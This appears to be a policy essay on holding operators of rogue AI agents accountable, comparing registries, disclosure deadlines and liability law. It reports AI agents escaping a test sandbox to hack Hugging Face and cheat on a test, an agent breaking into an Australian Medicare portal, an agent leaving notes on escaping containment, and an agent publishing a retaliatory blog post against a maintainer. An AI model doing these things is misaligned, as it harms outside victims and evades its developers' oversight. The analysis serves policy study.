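In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had turned off the filters that normally stop such work and put the models in an isolated environment, with outside access only for installing software packages. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, escaped through a flaw in that connection. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke in and took them.

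Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR also found that about 700 of those agents had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with its own monitoring, shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not know who was behind the attack, so it reported the matter to the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI identified itself five days later.

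Hugging Face had far better evidence than most phishing victims, who may have only a screenshot. Its log recorded more than 17,000 actions by the agents, but not who ran them or which model they used. An agent registry would not have provided that information, because the agents got in through software flaws and with stolen credentials. It came from OpenAI's records, which also showed that the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than rob anyone.

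Only Hugging Face and OpenAI could stop the agents. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems, and OpenAI, as their developer and operator, could shut them down altogether. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity, but sources told Reuters that the company did not know about the attack until after it was contained, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

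An accrediting body could have added little. These were test agents with no customers, so they would probably never have held a credential to revoke. The body could have threatened to withdraw OpenAI's accreditation as a provider, but OpenAI, like ICANN's largest registrars, would have been too big for the threat to be credible.

Once OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face did not need a registry to find someone to hold responsible either. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left open whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. OpenAI helped with the investigation, tightened its test environment and brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. These steps resemble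 the remediation plans that registrars promise ICANN, except that OpenAI set the terms itself.

A system that starts with complaints would also miss intrusions that victims do not notice. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not detected it. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left the tests connected to the internet.

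### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent, working without the safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not notice this intrusion either. The agent took public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

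The table compares the two cases. Its dates come from Cohen and colleagues and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old test and training runs |
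| OpenAI owned up | 21 July, in public | 10 September, by email |
| Days from break-in to owning up | 10 | 83 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Phishing victims often complain to the wrong company, but here OpenAI, the company responsible, wrote to the wrong desk, and the victim's staff took days to see how serious the message was. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for incidents like this one.

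By the time anyone looked, there was no agent left to cut off and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, so a reporting deadline would have helped more than any power of revocation. The review recommended that the government consider such a deadline. In November ministers announced plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia can do this without an agent registry because it already knows who OpenAI is. But the regulator would depend on companies searching their own records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back over billions of runs, and a company that would rather not find a breach could skip that search.

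### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free Python charting software matplotlib, rejected a small code change submitted on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The change came from an account called crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an AI agent, and the project accepts contributions only from people. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that the agent was running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run their own agents.

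The agent went through Shambaugh's earlier work on the project to write the post, which accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. Days later, it was still active on GitHub and nobody had admitted to running it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The operator eventually came forward, according to the title of a later post by Shambaugh in the AI Incident Database. Until then, Shambaugh could complain to GitHub and the blog's host, but not to the agent's operator.

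Shambaugh could easily prove what the agent had published, but it is much less clear that the post was abuse a registry should act on. A short list of harms that a company can verify, like the one in ICANN's contracts, would rightly exclude the post. A registry should not have to decide whether an accusation of hypocrisy is fair, and a human contributor could have published much the same complaint without losing an account.

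A platform could act without judging the post. It could require every agent's account to have a verified operator and suspend those that don't. The operator's name would stay private unless somebody showed evidence of harm. Registrars already suspend domain names when a new customer does not answer the verification message, whatever the website contains. The rule would not catch an agent that passes for a person, but this one made little effort to. Willison thought its code was clearly AI-generated, and its profile featured the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw.

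GitHub could have closed the account in minutes, and the blog's host could have removed the post, but neither could have prevented the agent from opening accounts elsewhere. The operator could have stopped the agent permanently. If a company supplied the model, it might also have been able to do so, provided it knew which customer was running the agent.

A rule requiring GitHub to identify the operator, like the seven-day rule for proxy services, would have given Shambaugh a name only if GitHub had collected one. He could also have sued the unknown operator and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over its records. But a lawsuit is a lot to spend on an insulting blog post, and the records might have contained only an email address.

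Volunteer projects have less power to discipline an agent's operator than organisations whose members have something to lose. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents began taking actuaries' professional exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. Colleagues can take away an actuary's qualification, but whoever ran the matplotlib agent may have had only a free account to lose.

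### Agents that no supplier can switch off

An open-weight model is one that its developer has released for download, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. The developer cannot recall the copies and usually does not know who has them.

When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company could not tell whether they were using a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with none. A developer could have intervened, by closing an account, only if the model was hosted, so Hugging Face had to plan for both possibilities.

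Hugging Face also needed an open-weight model for its own defence. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters rejected the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

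A law against running unregistered models would therefore have hurt the victim. Honest users would register or give up, while a criminal with a copy on a home computer would ignore the law and be hard to find. Police can seize the computer once they find it, if the country it is in cooperates.

An agent on its operator's own machine still needs other companies' services to do much harm. OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords to access accounts on four outside services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. They also used public code-sharing and screenshot websites. Each of those companies could have closed an account or blocked a connection if it had known. But an agent can replace a free account much faster than a phisher can rebuild a campaign. Hugging Face found that the attackers' control system moved from one public service to another by itself.

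The potential victim's own defences matter more against such agents than anyone's power to revoke. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. Most hotels cannot afford such monitoring and would have to buy protection from a company that filters traffic for many websites.

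### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers think courts can already deal with rogue agents. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most lawsuits against AI companies to rest on negligence, which requires the victim to show that the company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen. On this view lawmakers need not do much, because each well-publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Reuters's sources said that an OpenAI agent had left notes for later versions, including ways to escape a closed environment. If OpenAI's staff saw such notes before July, the company would find it hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

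Cohen and colleagues argue that the CFAA could apply too. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, and victims can sue for their losses. They suggest that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection might be reckless. Their best precedent is United States v. Morris (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had spread by itself through university, government and military computers.

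The argument is stronger on damage than on access, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access has to be intentional. OpenAI had set its models to attack a test, not Hugging Face, whereas Morris had deliberately released a program designed to get into other people's computers. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the breaking in. The three lawyers work for a firm that advises companies on this risk, so they have some reason to emphasise it.

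The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage online. Australia's review suggested a similar offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Some Australian experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

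For a company like OpenAI, liability law with a few fixes is a better tool than anything in the domain system. A court can award compensation and force a company to produce its logs, while ICANN can do neither. The prospect of a lawsuit also affects what companies do beforehand. Cohen and colleagues advise them to write down the risks, the containment measures and who approved each test with reduced safeguards, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence. A careless company might produce the paperwork and run the test anyway, but an investigator could at least see from the record who made each decision.

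Liability law works much less well for the other two kinds of operator. Victims cannot use it against a fraudster nobody can find, and a registry that verifies operators would help mainly by identifying someone to sue. Liability law also requires a loss large enough to be worth a lawsuit. Nobody has identified any loss to patients from the Medicare breach, which is a good reason to have a regulator that can impose penalties without proof of loss.

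Small losses from honest mistakes may be the most common problem. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. S. 5051 does not settle whether the customer, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should pay when an agent goes beyond its instructions, and the existing rules on unauthorised payments only partly fit the case. Few people would go to court over one hotel bill, so the customer would depend on the card company's refund rules, or on cheap arbitration if an agent registry offered it.
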